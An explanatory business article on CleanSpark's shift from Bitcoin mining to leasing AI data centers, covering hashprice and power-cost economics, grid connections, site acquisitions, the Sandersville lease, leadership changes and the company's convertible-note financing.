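# CleanSpark's shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data center leasing

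## Why Bitcoin miners' electricity became valuable to AI companies

CleanSpark is a Nasdaq-listed US company whose only business until October 2025 was running large halls of computers that mine Bitcoin. That month it announced it would also develop AI data centers, and in July 2026 it signed its first lease, worth $6.6 billion over 20 years. Other miners are making the same move. In the year to November 2025, public mining companies announced more than $12 billion of convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) and another $5 billion of secured notes. Much of that money was for AI sites, according to TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Upsizes Convertible Bonds to $1.15B as Bitcoin Miner Debt Wave Accelerates*.

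AI companies want Bitcoin miners' access to electricity. A miner often already has land, a substation and a utility's agreement to supply tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW), while a newcomer can wait years to get them. The miners' computers are useless for AI because their chips can perform only the calculation that Bitcoin requires.

### How a Bitcoin miner earns money

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bookkeeper. Its transactions enter a shared ledger in batches called blocks, and anyone with the right machines can compete to add the next block. Each machine guesses a number, runs it through a fixed formula with the block's data, and tries again with a different number until the output falls below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the only way to win more often is to guess faster. The winner receives a set number of new bitcoin, called the block reward, plus the fees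 that users attached to their transactions.

Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. One petahash per second (PH/s) is a million billion guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 1,000 PH/s.

Roughly every four years, the Bitcoin software cuts the block reward in half. The latest halving, in April 2024, cut it from 6.25 bitcoin to 3.125. A miner with the same machines and the same power bill then produced half as many coins. Transaction fees have replaced almost none of the lost coins. In the second half of November 2026, they added 0.61% to the new coins, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

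The total amount of new bitcoin also stays about the same when miners add machines, because every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the difficulty of the guessing so that blocks arrive every ten minutes on average. Blocks came every 9 minutes and 18 seconds in the period that ended on 27 November, so difficulty rose by 7.61%. At the target pace, the network produces 144 blocks a day and earns 3.125 new bitcoin for each, or 450 a day in total. Each miner's expected share of those coins is its share of the hashrate. With the network at 1,038.6 EH/s, one PH/s earns 450 ÷ 1,038,600, or about 0.000433 bitcoin a day. Fees bring that to 0.000436.

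Multiplying this by the price of Bitcoin gives the daily revenue from one PH/s, which the industry calls hashprice. Bitcoin traded at $44,586 late on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Slips Below $50,000 as Crypto Selling Extends Decline* (2026). At that price, hashprice works out at $19.44. Two days later, a widely used hashprice index stood at a record low of $19.04, according to Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026).

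Whether $19.04 is enough depends on the cost of electricity. CleanSpark's machines ran at 50 EH/s in late 2025 and used 16.07 joules per trillion guesses, according to Blockspace's *Inside CleanSpark's FY 2025 earnings call*. At that efficiency, one PH/s draws 16.07 kilowatts, or 386 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. On the February call transcribed in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *CleanSpark, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Gary Vecchiarelli said the company paid 5.6 cents per kWh in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the electricity costs $21.60 a day. The table compares this cost with hashprice at three different times. Belov gives the two later figures, and the earliest is a weekly estimate from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026).

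| Date in 2026 | Revenue from 1 PH/s per day | Electricity at 5.6 cents per kWh | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | $33.10 | $21.60 | $11.50 |
| 29 November | $25.93 | $21.60 | $4.33 |
| 6 December | $19.04 | $21.60 | −$2.56 |

In five weeks, the same machines went from earning a decent margin to earning less than their electricity cost. Difficulty fell slightly, from 148 trillion to 145 trillion, so the loss came from a drop in Bitcoin's price. The miner controls neither difficulty nor price. At the late-November difficulty, this fleet needs a Bitcoin price of about $49,500 to cover its power, and each extra cent per kWh raises that break-even price by about $8,800.

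These figures are rough. The fleet and power price data are from late 2025, and CleanSpark has since reported that its power price rose by about a cent in the spring of 2026. The figures also exclude the costs of staff, repairs and buying the machines. However, a miner can save money by switching off during hours when power is expensive, which a daily average doesn't reflect.

A miner can also buy better machines. Belov compared two models from the manufacturer Bitmain at an electricity price of 5 cents per kWh. The newer S21 XP earned about 77 cents a day after electricity costs, while the older S19K Pro lost about a dollar a day. The S21 XP breaks even when electricity costs 5.9 cents per kWh, and the S19K Pro at 3.5 cents. But as competitors also buy better machines, the network's hashrate rises, and mining difficulty rises with it.

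CleanSpark's accounts show that it took in almost $100,000 per bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025, up from $84,000 a year earlier, but its gross margin fell from about 57% to 47%. Vecchiarelli blamed mainly the rise in mining difficulty, which had reached a record 155.97 trillion that October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

Difficulty falls when miners switch off their machines, and those who remain then earn more. By mid-June 2026 it was about 20% below the record. But this relief comes late and is usually partial. Belov cites an estimate that the reset due in mid-December will cut difficulty by 6.59%. At an unchanged Bitcoin price, that would raise revenue from $19.04 to about $20.40, still below the $21.60 in the example.

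CleanSpark went from a net profit of $364.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 to a loss of $987 million in the next, according to *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss* (Baird, 2026). About two-thirds of that loss was a non-cash markdown of the bitcoin it holds, according to *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The rest is harder to dismiss because revenue also fell by a quarter, to $577 million.

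### The same megawatt with an AI tenant

One megawatt powers about 62 PH/s of CleanSpark's mining fleet. At the hashprice of early November 2026, that would earn roughly $260,000 a year after electricity, but at December's it would lose money. On the August call, management projected that the leased site at Sandersville, Georgia, would bring in an average of about $330 million a year from nearly 250 MW, or $1.3 million per megawatt, with the tenant paying the running costs (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *CleanSpark, Inc. FQ3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). This is a forecast for a building that does not exist yet, but the gap is wide enough to explain why miners want AI tenants.

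The buildings at Bitcoin mining sites are an obstacle to using them for AI, because mining is one of the least demanding uses of a large electricity supply. Mining halls need only fans, a roof and a modest internet connection. If the power fails for an hour, the miner loses only an hour's income, so miners often agree to be an interruptible load, a customer that accepts some hours of disconnection a year in return for cheaper power or earlier access to it.

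An AI data center has to keep running because an outage can halt a training job spread over thousands of chips or cut off people using a service. Operators therefore install batteries, backup generators and duplicate power lines. AI chips also produce so much heat in each rack that fans are no longer enough, and the newest chips need liquid cooling. The computers exchange huge volumes of data with the outside world, which requires high-capacity fiber, preferably along more than one route.

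The size of a site also matters. CleanSpark had grown by collecting sites of less than 100 MW. Its chief executive, Matt Schultz, said in February that when the company looked at the AI market, it found that the demand was for larger sites, and that Sandersville was the only one it owned at the time that could serve a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the few technology companies that run computing at the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

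This equipment costs money and uses power. Gross capacity is everything a site can draw from the grid, while critical IT load is the part left for the tenant's computers after cooling and electrical losses. At Sandersville, nearly 250 MW gross yields 175 MW critical, a ratio of 70%. Comparisons between sites should use the same measure, because the gross figure makes the same site look over 40% bigger. Management estimates that construction costs $10 million to $12 million per critical megawatt, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion for the whole site, which is many times the cost of a mine's sheds and fans.

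Little of an existing mine can be reused in an AI data center, but its grid connection can save the tenant time. When an analyst asked in August whether the Sandersville budget benefited from existing infrastructure, chief business officer Harry Sudock said CleanSpark had bought a separate 122-acre parcel down the road and was starting from bare ground. Only the substation carried over. Sudock called its value to the budget "very modest", but said it was critical to winning the tenant because the site already had a working grid connection and could draw power at once.

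### Landlord, host or cloud company

Press reports on miners and AI often speak of "hosting", a word that covers three different businesses.

A Bitcoin miner can serve AI companies in three ways. As a landlord, it builds a site with power and cooling, and the tenant installs and runs its own computers. In the second arrangement, usually called colocation, the customer still owns the machines, but the miner buys the electricity, employs the technicians and is responsible for outages, in return for a fee. Many miners did this for other people's Bitcoin machines long before the AI boom. The third is a cloud service, in which the miner buys AI chips and rents out computing time on them. This brings in the most revenue per megawatt, but the chips can cost more than the building, and newer chips may offer cheaper computing within a few years.

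As a landlord, CleanSpark bears the risk that it builds late or over budget and the risk that its tenant stops paying. The tenant bears the risk that today's chips soon become obsolete, at least until the lease ends.

In a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Net operating income (NOI) is rent less the landlord's costs of running the property, before interest, tax and depreciation. Under a strict triple-net lease those costs are close to zero, so NOI nearly equals rent. Management assumes the two are equal at Sandersville, where rent of $6.6 billion over 20 years averages $330 million a year, which is also its figure for average yearly NOI. The landlord still has to pay interest on the money borrowed for the building out of that sum.

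The average annual rent over a 20-year lease can be misleading, because most such leases contain an escalator, a fixed yearly rise in rent. With a hypothetical escalator of 3%, the first year's rent is about 74% of the average and the last year's is about 131%. The landlord's debt is usually largest in the early years, when the rent is lowest.

Rent starts when a data hall is ready for service, meaning the landlord has handed it over in working order. Schultz told analysts in February that under some of the sector's early leases, a single day's delay cost the landlord significant revenue. He presented better terms on delays as a reward for having waited.

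### How scarce is a grid connection?

Schultz said in August that the supply of AI computing was limited by a shortage of energized power on land with room for a whole campus, not by chips or capital. He expected the shortage to last for years. The value of a miner's site depends on this claim, and Schultz has a financial interest in it because his company has such sites to lease.

Conditions in the wider power industry help explain why miners' electricity became valuable to AI companies. US utilities have repeatedly raised their demand forecasts since 2023, largely because of data centers. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and by 2025 American buyers commonly waited two years or more for them. Even approved power takes time to arrive. When CleanSpark bought its land at Sealy, Texas, in October 2025, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, had already approved 285 MW for it,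 but in February 2026 the company still did not expect the first 207 MW until early 2027.

The choices of CleanSpark's own tenant also suggest that power available now is worth much more than power promised for later, though one tenant is weak evidence. The tenant leased Sandersville, where the power was on. For the Texas sites, where it was not, the tenant took only an exclusivity period, during which the owner can't negotiate with anyone else but neither side has to sign a lease. CFi.CN reported in November that this period had expired without a lease because of changes in regulation, though talks continue.

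The shortage may be less severe than it appears. Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center, so a developer can file for the same project in several places and build wherever it gets approval first. Such duplicate requests cause the queues, and forecasts that rely on them, to overstate demand. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large power users to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection, and ERCOT postponed its decisions on the first batch of applicants.

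Schultz welcomed the audit, arguing that it would favor serious developers. Vecchiarelli said on the same call that several owners had brought their sites to CleanSpark shortly before a deadline under Senate Bill 6, which he took as a sign that they were short of capital. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that capital is not the constraint, because at least some projects in the Texas queue seem to lack the money to be built. If the audit removes those projects, CleanSpark may acquire sites cheaply, as its managers hope. But the remaining projects will also get their connections sooner, which will reduce the rent a connected site can command.

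Data centers can also get around the shortage by generating their own power on site, usually from gas, an arrangement known as "behind the meter". Sudock said in August that even low forecasts of data center growth could not come true without it, and that CleanSpark was looking into it. If he is right, the grid is too small for the demand, which helps anyone who already has a connection, but developers will also gain experience building without one. For now, on-site generation faces delays too, because gas turbines have long waiting lists.

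How much an easing of the power shortage would hurt CleanSpark depends on when it comes. The lease at Sandersville fixes the rent for 20 years. The company's Texas land has no tenant, and the rent there will depend on how scarce power is in 2027 and 2028, when the company expects to have it at the site.

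## The mining sites and their power contracts

CleanSpark began as an energy company, selling equipment and software from 2014 for microgrids, which are small local networks with their own solar panels, batteries or generators that can run apart from the main grid. It entered Bitcoin mining in December 2020 by buying ATL Data Centers, which ran a small mine in College Park, Georgia, near Atlanta's airport. ATL had 3,471 machines with a combined hashrate of 190 PH/s, according to CleanSpark's *Form 10-K* (2022), its annual report for the year ending September 2022.

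CleanSpark bought ATL with shares worth $21.2 million and took on about $6.9 million of its debts. It valued ATL's mining equipment at $5.7 million. It put a higher value, $9.8 million, on a contract for what it called "a critical input" to mining at prices far below the market. CleanSpark did not name the input, but it was probably electricity, since a mine uses little else.

At first the company kept its energy business and added to it, buying a solar firm, Solar Watt Solutions, for $6.7 million in February 2021. By June 2022 management had decided to keep only the mining, and in November the company sold most of the energy software. CleanSpark had also acquired a few ordinary data center customers with ATL, who rented rack space and cloud services and brought in about $525,000 a year. It was getting rid of these customers in December 2022, less than three years before it announced its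 move into AI data centers.

### Buying sites in a downturn

CleanSpark's first purchases were small. In May 2021 it paid $4.7 million for the College Park building, which ATL had been renting. That August it bought an office building on seven acres in Norcross, northeast of Atlanta, for $6.55 million. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* describes how the company turned the building into an immersion-cooled mine, where the machines sit in tanks of liquid that carries off heat but does not conduct electricity.

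CleanSpark acquired its larger Georgia sites in 2022, when Bitcoin's price had fallen and many miners were short of cash. On 17 August it bought a mine in Washington, a small town in eastern Georgia, from WAHA and SPRE. The $23.9 million price covered about 3,400 machines ($9.1 million) and the land and buildings ($14.8 million). CleanSpark financed part of it with a seller loan at 12% and took over a mortgage at 13%.

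The annual report gives the site's capacity as a hashrate, about 1 EH/s, which can be converted to a rough figure in megawatts. The machines that came with the site averaged 100 trillion guesses per second each, and a machine of that generation draws about 3 kilowatts. One EH/s therefore takes 10,000 machines and 30 MW, so CleanSpark paid about $0.5 million per MW for the land and buildings. The same method gives 78 MW for CleanSpark's planned expansion to 2.6 EH/s. Washington has 86 MW today, so the estimate seems roughly right.

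On 8 October 2022 CleanSpark took over the Sandersville mine from Mawson Infrastructure Group. The purchase included 6,349 machines, 41 modular data centers (prefabricated units that hold the machines) and the lease on 16.35 acres, but not the land. The site could support 2.4 EH/s, or about 72 MW by the same estimate, and CleanSpark expected to reach 7 EH/s, or about 210 MW. It now has nearly 250 MW there, all leased to its AI tenant. On the August 2026 call transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Schultz said the purchase came at a politically and economically difficult time for the previous owner.

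These sites cost little compared with the machines inside them. At the end of September 2022, just before the Sandersville purchase, CleanSpark's property and equipment had cost $430 million, of which mining machines made up 83% and land and buildings 8%. The company expected used machines to last three years. The grid connections have lasted longer and, if Schultz is right about the shortage of power, have become more valuable.

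CleanSpark later expanded beyond Georgia. By August 2024 it was also mining in Mississippi and had bought its first site in Wyoming. In October 2024 it acquired GRIID Infrastructure, a miner with sites in Tennessee. CleanSpark's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, shows that the company issued 5.03 million shares worth $60.7 million for a business acquisition in the six months to March 2025, which include the GRIID deal. That sum excludes GRIID's debts, which CleanSpark also took on.

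By September 2025, CleanSpark had contracts for 1,027 MW of power, according to Futu's *10-K*, a summary of that year's annual report. Another summary, The Bitcoin Pulse's *CLEANSPARK, INC. Annual Report Released* (2025), puts Georgia's share at 620 MW, which leaves about 407 MW for Tennessee, Mississippi and Wyoming together. By then CleanSpark owned more than 336,000 mining machines, almost 100 times as many as ATL had brought.

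### What the electricity costs

CleanSpark buys its power from utilities. In Washington, Georgia, it deals with the local utility and with the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG), which sells wholesale power to city-owned utilities across the state. The cities of Sandersville, College Park and Norcross also buy from MEAG. In Tennessee, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority is a similar wholesale supplier.

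CleanSpark has not fixed its power price at all its sites. In 2022 it told investors that it had "significant exposure to market fluctuations in energy prices" through its suppliers, and warned that prices would probably stay high in 2023. In 2026 it still listed its dependence on regulated power rates as a risk. Some of its power costs therefore depend on wholesale prices, and others on the rates that utilities and their regulators set.

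CleanSpark paid an average of 4.9 cents per kWh in the last quarter of 2024, 5.9 cents in the third quarter of 2025 and 5.6 cents in the fourth. Vecchiarelli gave these figures on the February 2026 call, transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence. He said the price rose over the year partly because the company chose to keep its machines on during expensive hours when mining still earned more than the power cost, instead of switching them off at a fixed price threshold.

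The company's accounts can be used to estimate what that threshold should have been. In the last quarter of 2025, CleanSpark's direct mining costs were $95.6 million. If nearly all of this was electricity at 5.6 cents per kWh, the company used about 1.7 billion kWh, an average draw of 773 MW. Revenue was $181.2 million, or 10.6 cents per kWh. Mining was therefore worth continuing whenever power cost less than about 10.6 cents per kWh, even though buying power at those prices could raise the average price the company paid.

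That threshold has since fallen by more than half. At the record-low hashprice of 6 December 2026, the same fleet would earn 4.9 cents per kWh, so it would lose money every hour at a fixed power price of 5.6 cents. A market-based price is harder to predict, but mining can still cover the cost of power in some cheap hours, often at night or in mild weather.

The rise of one cent per kWh that Vecchiarelli reported for the second quarter of 2026 may be overstated. On 1.7 billion kWh, an extra cent would cost about $17 million a quarter. But the gross margin he reported, about 38% on revenue of $138 million, implies costs of about $86 million, only $4 million more than in the previous quarter. He also said that the machines had run more of the time, which should have raised the bill further. More efficient machines could explain part of the gap, but more likely he rounded up an increase of a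 fraction of a cent.

### When the utility can switch a mine off

A miner can choose to switch off to save money, but under an interruptible contract the utility can also require it to. Schultz said in August that utilities sometimes offer power from a new plant on these terms first, because they do not yet know how reliably the plant will run. He gave the example of a contract with 90 hours of cuts a year, which would let a miner run about 99% of the time. Once the plant has proved reliable, he said, the utility can convert the supply to firm power, which it commits to deliver at all hours.

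CleanSpark also has a 15 MW site in South Dakota, where the utility created an interruptible tariff for blockchain companies. Schultz said in February that power there cost less than at almost any of the company's other sites. He planned to move machines to sites like it when AI data centers displaced them elsewhere.

### How long the contracts last

On the November 2025 call excerpted in AllMind's *CLSK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, CleanSpark's management said it had signed 285 MW of "long-term power supply agreements" in Texas. The company had no mine on the land they covered. Its early mining business relied on power agreements that were shorter or less certain.

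CleanSpark spread the value of ATL's below-market power contract over five years from the purchase and expected to finish writing it off around December 2025. That period is an accounting estimate, and the parties may have been able to renew the contract. Still, the company counted on below-market prices for only a quarter of the length of the Sandersville lease.

CleanSpark also kept machines at a New York site run by another company, Coinmint. Their agreement lasted one year and then renewed for three months at a time. In December 2022 it covered about 16,400 machines, more than a quarter of those in operation.

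A third agreement was longer and much larger, but had supplied no power by then. In March 2022 Lancium, a Texas developer of sites for energy-intensive computing, agreed to host CleanSpark's machines for five years and provide 200 MW, more than the roughly 170 MW that CleanSpark's entire fleet needed at the end of that year. Lancium then ran short of capital, and in December it expected its sites to be ready in late 2023 or later. CleanSpark had paid no deposit, so it lost only time. The delay is a reason to count a miner's contracted power separately from its energized power.

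Because the contracts were often short, much of a site's long-term value must come from its physical connection to the grid. A utility that has built a substation for a customer has good reason to keep selling power through it, so the customer can usually expect service to continue, though not necessarily at the same price.

An AI company needs that connection to transfer from the mine to its data center, and Schultz says it will at Sandersville. CleanSpark plans to keep mining there until the day it switches the power to the tenant's building. The tenant signed a 20-year lease on that basis, which suggests that it found the supply arrangements acceptable. Neither company has published enough detail to show whether the utility will supply the data center under the existing contract or a new one.

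Cheap mining power is harder to pass on to an AI tenant. The South Dakota tariff is for blockchain companies, so an AI tenant would presumably need different terms. Other interruptible contracts would have to be changed to firm supply, or the tenant would need enough batteries and generators to cover the cuts. A low power price would also benefit CleanSpark only indirectly, because a tenant on a triple-net lease pays the site's running costs. CleanSpark could try to charge more rent for a site with cheap power, but it mainly offers tenants a certain number of megawatts by a certain date.

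### The contest for power in Cheyenne

Schultz's main example of how mining secures power is Cheyenne, Wyoming. In October 2025 he told CNBC that CleanSpark had beaten Microsoft to 100 MW of power there, according to Newsio's *Why bitcoin miner CleanSpark beat Microsoft for Wyoming AI data center deal* (2025). He said the company could deploy a 100 MW mine in about six months, while a proper AI data center would take three to six years.

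He told the story again in February 2026, without naming the rival. This time he said CleanSpark had won because it promised to start paying power bills within six months, instead of a year and a half. He also gave a much shorter construction time for a hyperscaler's data center, 12 months at best and 18 to 24 months on average.

Even the shorter gap matters to a utility. At CleanSpark's average price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a customer that draws 100 MW around the clock pays about $49 million a year. A utility with power ready that chooses the slower customer gives up that income until the data center opens, unless it can sell the electricity elsewhere. Schultz said smaller communities in particular want to earn money from new power quickly.

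It is less clear how much CleanSpark won against Microsoft. Schultz is the only source for the account. Microsoft is a plausible rival because it already had data centers in Cheyenne, but it may have wanted the power on different terms or for a later date.

The company's earlier announcements also describe an ordinary purchase. In August 2024, CleanSpark (2024) announced that it had signed contracts for 75 MW in Wyoming and completed the purchase of its first site there, with 30 MW. Data Center Map's *CleanSpark Cheyenne 1* lists two purchased sites totaling 75 MW and a possible 55 MW expansion. Schultz said in August 2026 that the company had a total of 100 MW in Wyoming, so the 100 MW in his story seems to include the 75 MW from 2024. The contest may have been over those first contracts or only the last 25 MW.

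Schultz's claim that a mine can be built quickly has better support. *Bitcoin Mining Operations to Expand in Cheyenne* (Sonntag, 2024) reported that the company expected the first site to be running before the end of that year, within five months of the purchase. This was only a plan, and it covered just 30 MW, but it fits Schultz's claim.

### Mining as a way to hold power for AI

Schultz wants to repeat this elsewhere. CleanSpark would accept power that is available immediately, even if it is interruptible, and bring in modular mining units within 90 days. It would buy enough land around them for a data center and build to a tenant's design while mining revenue covered the power bill. When the building was ready, CleanSpark would switch the power to it and move the mining units to the next site. The company already owns many of these units, so it would not have to buy new ones each time.

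In February Schultz compared mining in this role to a loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers, except that mining made money. At December's hashprice, mining on average no longer makes money. Running 100 MW for a year at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour would lose about $6 million, before staff and repairs. CleanSpark could reduce that loss by switching off its machines, but it would then pay the utility less, and prompt payment is why the utility would choose a miner.

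The loss would still be small compared with what an AI tenant could pay. At Sandersville's projected average of $1.3 million per MW, 100 MW would bring in about $130 million a year. Holding power at a loss for two or three years makes sense if a tenant eventually comes, but otherwise the company is left with a mine that loses money.

Most of CleanSpark's sites are small, which makes them less likely to attract a tenant. If 70% of their power could go to critical IT load, as at Sandersville, Cheyenne's 100 MW would support about 70 MW of IT load, Washington's 86 MW would support about 60 MW, and the 60 MW site in Jackson, Tennessee, would support 42 MW, compared with 175 MW at Sandersville. Schultz said in August that sophisticated buyers wanted room to grow to gigawatts rather than a single data hall.

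Small sites may suit other customers. On the November 2025 call, management said its sites around Atlanta's airport, with over 100 MW in total and good fiber connections, were already in "extremely high demand". But when Schultz reviewed the portfolio in August 2026, Sandersville was still the only site with a signed lease.

CleanSpark got Sandersville by buying an existing mine from a struggling owner, not by outbidding a hyperscaler with a promise of early payment. Mining then used the site's power as it grew from about 72 MW to nearly 250 MW, until a tenant arrived. This supports Schultz's argument that mining helps a company hold power, but the argument that it helps win power against larger companies rests mostly on Cheyenne, which has no AI tenant.

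### The proposed expansion at Washington, Georgia

Washington could become a stronger case if its power supply expands. Schultz said in August that MEAG and the local utility had asked CleanSpark to submit a line study for an expansion of up to 500 MW. The study would examine whether the transmission lines can carry the extra load. The full expansion would raise the site's capacity from 86 MW to 586 MW, more than twice that of Sandersville. CleanSpark also has options to acquire several hundred acres next to the substation.

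The utilities' request is encouraging because it suggests they want a larger customer there, but a study is an early step. MEAG needs enough generation to supply the load, and if the lines cannot carry it, someone has to pay for new ones. Schultz did not say when the power would be available.

He said that interest in the Washington site had jumped in the previous 48 hours, after the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data center projects. Companies were asking whether anyone already had exclusivity. Delays in Texas make sites elsewhere more attractive to tenants who need space in 2027 or 2028, but only the first 86 MW at Washington is certain to be available by then.

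CleanSpark had 1.8 GW of contracted power in August 2026. CleanSpark (2026) reported in May that its contracted power had doubled in a year and included 585 MW in Texas that ERCOT had approved, though ERCOT has since introduced a further review. The remaining 1.2 GW or so is in other states. The mining fleet used less than 800 MW on average in late 2025, so more than half of the 1.8 GW was probably not yet producing revenue.

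The table lists the sites for which management has given individual or combined figures. It omits the Mississippi mines, several in Georgia, and the site in Ripley, Tennessee.

| Site | State | MW | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandersville | Georgia | Nearly 250 | Energized, leased to an AI tenant |
| Sites around Atlanta's airport | Georgia | Over 100 | Energized |
| Cheyenne | Wyoming | 100 | Energized, by Schultz's account |
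| Washington | Georgia | 86 | Energized |
| Jackson | Tennessee | 60 | Contracted |
| South Dakota site | South Dakota | 15 | Contracted, interruptible |
| Brazoria, first phase | Texas | 300 | Contracted, final ERCOT decision pending |
| Sealy | Texas | 285 | Contracted, final ERCOT decision pending |
| Washington expansion | Georgia | Up to 500 more | Planned, line study submitted |
| Brazoria, second phase | Texas | 300 | Planned, ERCOT status undecided |

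## The change of strategy in October 2025 and the $1.15 billion of notes that followed

In May 2025, CleanSpark had almost 1 GW of power under contract and intended to use it for Bitcoin mining. Zach Bradford, then its chief executive, called the company "the last pure play Bitcoin miner" when presenting its results that month (CleanSpark, 2025). He said every comparable listed miner had taken on a second business.

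For several of them, that business was AI. Core Scientific had been signing contracts since 2024 with CoreWeave, which rents out computing time on AI chips. *CleanSpark Shares Surge After Bitcoin Miner Joins Pivot to AI* (Pan, 2025) reported that Core Scientific and another miner, TeraWulf, had multibillion-dollar AI contracts and much higher share prices by October 2025.

Bradford thought their departure was good for CleanSpark. With fewer miners buying machines, manufacturers had to offer better terms, and CleanSpark had just saved about $10 million on a $76.6 million order. He also expected to buy sites from miners that were leaving the industry. Mining earned a 53% gross margin, and the next halving was about three years away. "There is no better time to acquire Bitcoin than right now," he said. Another advantage, in his view, was that a mine can switch off when power is scarce.

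Bradford's doubts about AI were about demand from customers. When an analyst asked about reports that hyperscalers such as Microsoft were cutting back, he replied that they were still building for themselves but canceling plans to rent space from others. He called it "reckless" to build without a customer, saying chips were changing so quickly that a five-year-old data center was already obsolete.

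The bet on Bitcoin turned out badly, as its price fell from about $101,000 on the day of the call to less than half that in December 2026. Bradford also underestimated how much space the largest technology companies would rent. But CleanSpark kept his rule about customers when it changed strategy. In November 2025 his successor, Matt Schultz, told analysts that he didn't have to start construction until he had a lease.

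### From Bradford to Schultz

Bradford resigned as chief executive on 10 August 2025, three days after appearing on a results call in that role (CleanSpark, 2025). He had held the job since 2019 and cited family reasons for leaving, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Chair Matt Schultz Returns as CEO* (2025). Schultz, the executive chairman, who had founded the company and previously run it, succeeded him. He said he would provide "stability, continuity, and forward momentum" and keep to the existing priorities.

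CleanSpark's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing that announces important events to investors, states that Bradford's resignation from the board involved no disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. No direct evidence links his resignation to the change of strategy, though a connection is a reasonable suspicion because the change came only ten weeks later. The separation agreement bars disparagement and gives CleanSpark the final say over public statements about his departure, which makes the official account hard to check.

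Finance chief Gary Vecchiarelli later put the cost of the separation at about $25 million, little of it in cash. Bradford's salary, bonus, unused leave and security payment came to $2.7 million, and he also received 14.4 bitcoin, worth about $1.6 million at the average price CleanSpark got for its coins that quarter. Most of the remaining $20.7 million must have been share awards. The company granted him 1.73 million new share units, half of them available immediately, and released another 720,000 that he already held. He would lose any units still outstanding if he joined a competitor within two years.

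### What CleanSpark announced on 20 October

On 20 October, CleanSpark (2025) announced that it would develop and operate AI data centers as well as mine Bitcoin. It had hired Jeffrey Thomas to lead the work. He had been president of AI data centers at Humain, a Saudi AI company, where he ran the kingdom's multibillion-dollar program to build them. CleanSpark credited him with a part in 19 ventures that had created more than $12 billion for shareholders, but it didn't name the ventures. Pan reported that Thomas's first task was to hire a team.

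The company had also reviewed its sites for AI use and picked Georgia as a region where it could convert mines or expand. Scott Garrison, its head of development, said CleanSpark had recently contracted for more power and property at College Park, near Atlanta's airport, where it had started mining in 2020. He did not give the price or the number of megawatts.

Thomas's appointment and the College Park contracts were the only firm commitments in the announcement. CleanSpark had no tenant and gave no construction budget or opening date. It was only "evaluating" giga-campuses, its term for sites that draw about 1 GW. Its purchase of land at Sealy, Texas, that month was a more substantial commitment.

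On the November results call (CleanSpark, 2025), Schultz placed College Park in the smallest of Thomas's three size groups for AI sites. The largest sites, at around 1 GW, mainly train new models, while sites of 200 to 800 MW may combine training with inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Small sites close to cities, such as College Park and nearby Norcross, suit inference that needs a very quick response. Schultz ranked demand for these two sites second only to demand for Sandersville, but neither had a tenant by August 2026.

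### The agreement with Submer

Eight days after hiring Thomas, CleanSpark (2025) named Submer as its first partner for AI data centers. Submer, a Barcelona company, makes liquid-cooling systems and prefabricated parts for data centers. CleanSpark already used Submer's equipment in some mines, and Thomas knew Submer's chief executive from his time at Humain.

The plan was to do more of the construction in a factory. CleanSpark would build the shell of a data center, and Submer would deliver the power, cooling and plumbing as finished modules. Normally, electricians, plumbers and other crews have to work inside the building at the same time. Schultz said that, by early estimates, this approach would save 10% to 15% compared with building everything on site, and that the work would go much faster. But Submer was still setting up its factory in Houston, and the two companies hadn't yet built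 an AI data center together in the US.

Submer (2025) described the deal as a partnership drawing on 3 GW of CleanSpark's land and power "under development". CleanSpark itself reported just over 1 GW in its portfolio and more than 2 GW in a pipeline it didn't yet own. In the non-binding agreement, the companies agreed only to look for projects that might justify a contract, though Thomas hoped to sign definitive agreements within weeks.

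In February 2026, more than three months later, Schultz was still calling the Submer agreement a memorandum of understanding. He presented it as an exception to CleanSpark's practice of announcing only firm contracts. Neither company appears to have announced a definitive agreement since. Submer may have contributed to designs or won orders that were not made public, but the promised contract did not come on schedule.

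### How the notes worked

CleanSpark funded its new strategy by selling $1.15 billion of convertible notes in November 2025. The notes pay no interest and are due on 15 February 2032, according to the terms CleanSpark (2025) published on 10 November. They are unsecured, so if the company fails to pay, their holders have no claim on a particular site or on its bitcoin. A group of firms led by Cantor Fitzgerald bought the notes for resale to large investors, according to Katten, the law firm that advised CleanSpark.

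The sale closed on 13 November and brought in about $1.13 billion after fees. The buyers also had an option to buy another $150 million of notes, which they seem not to have used. Vecchiarelli put total debt at the end of December at about $1.8 billion, which matches these notes plus $650 million of convertible notes from December 2024.

CleanSpark immediately spent about $460 million buying back 30.6 million of its shares. It paid $15.03 each, the closing price on 10 November, the day it set the terms of the notes. The sellers were investors who were buying the notes. This is common in convertible deals because many of the buyers are hedge funds that sell borrowed shares to protect themselves against a fall in the price, and a buyback gives them a ready buyer at a known price. Vecchiarelli said the buyback had helped sell the notes and called it a bet that the shares would rise.

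In May, the company had seen less reason to make that bet. When an analyst asked about selling bitcoin to buy back shares, Bradford said he would rather invest in getting more bitcoin.

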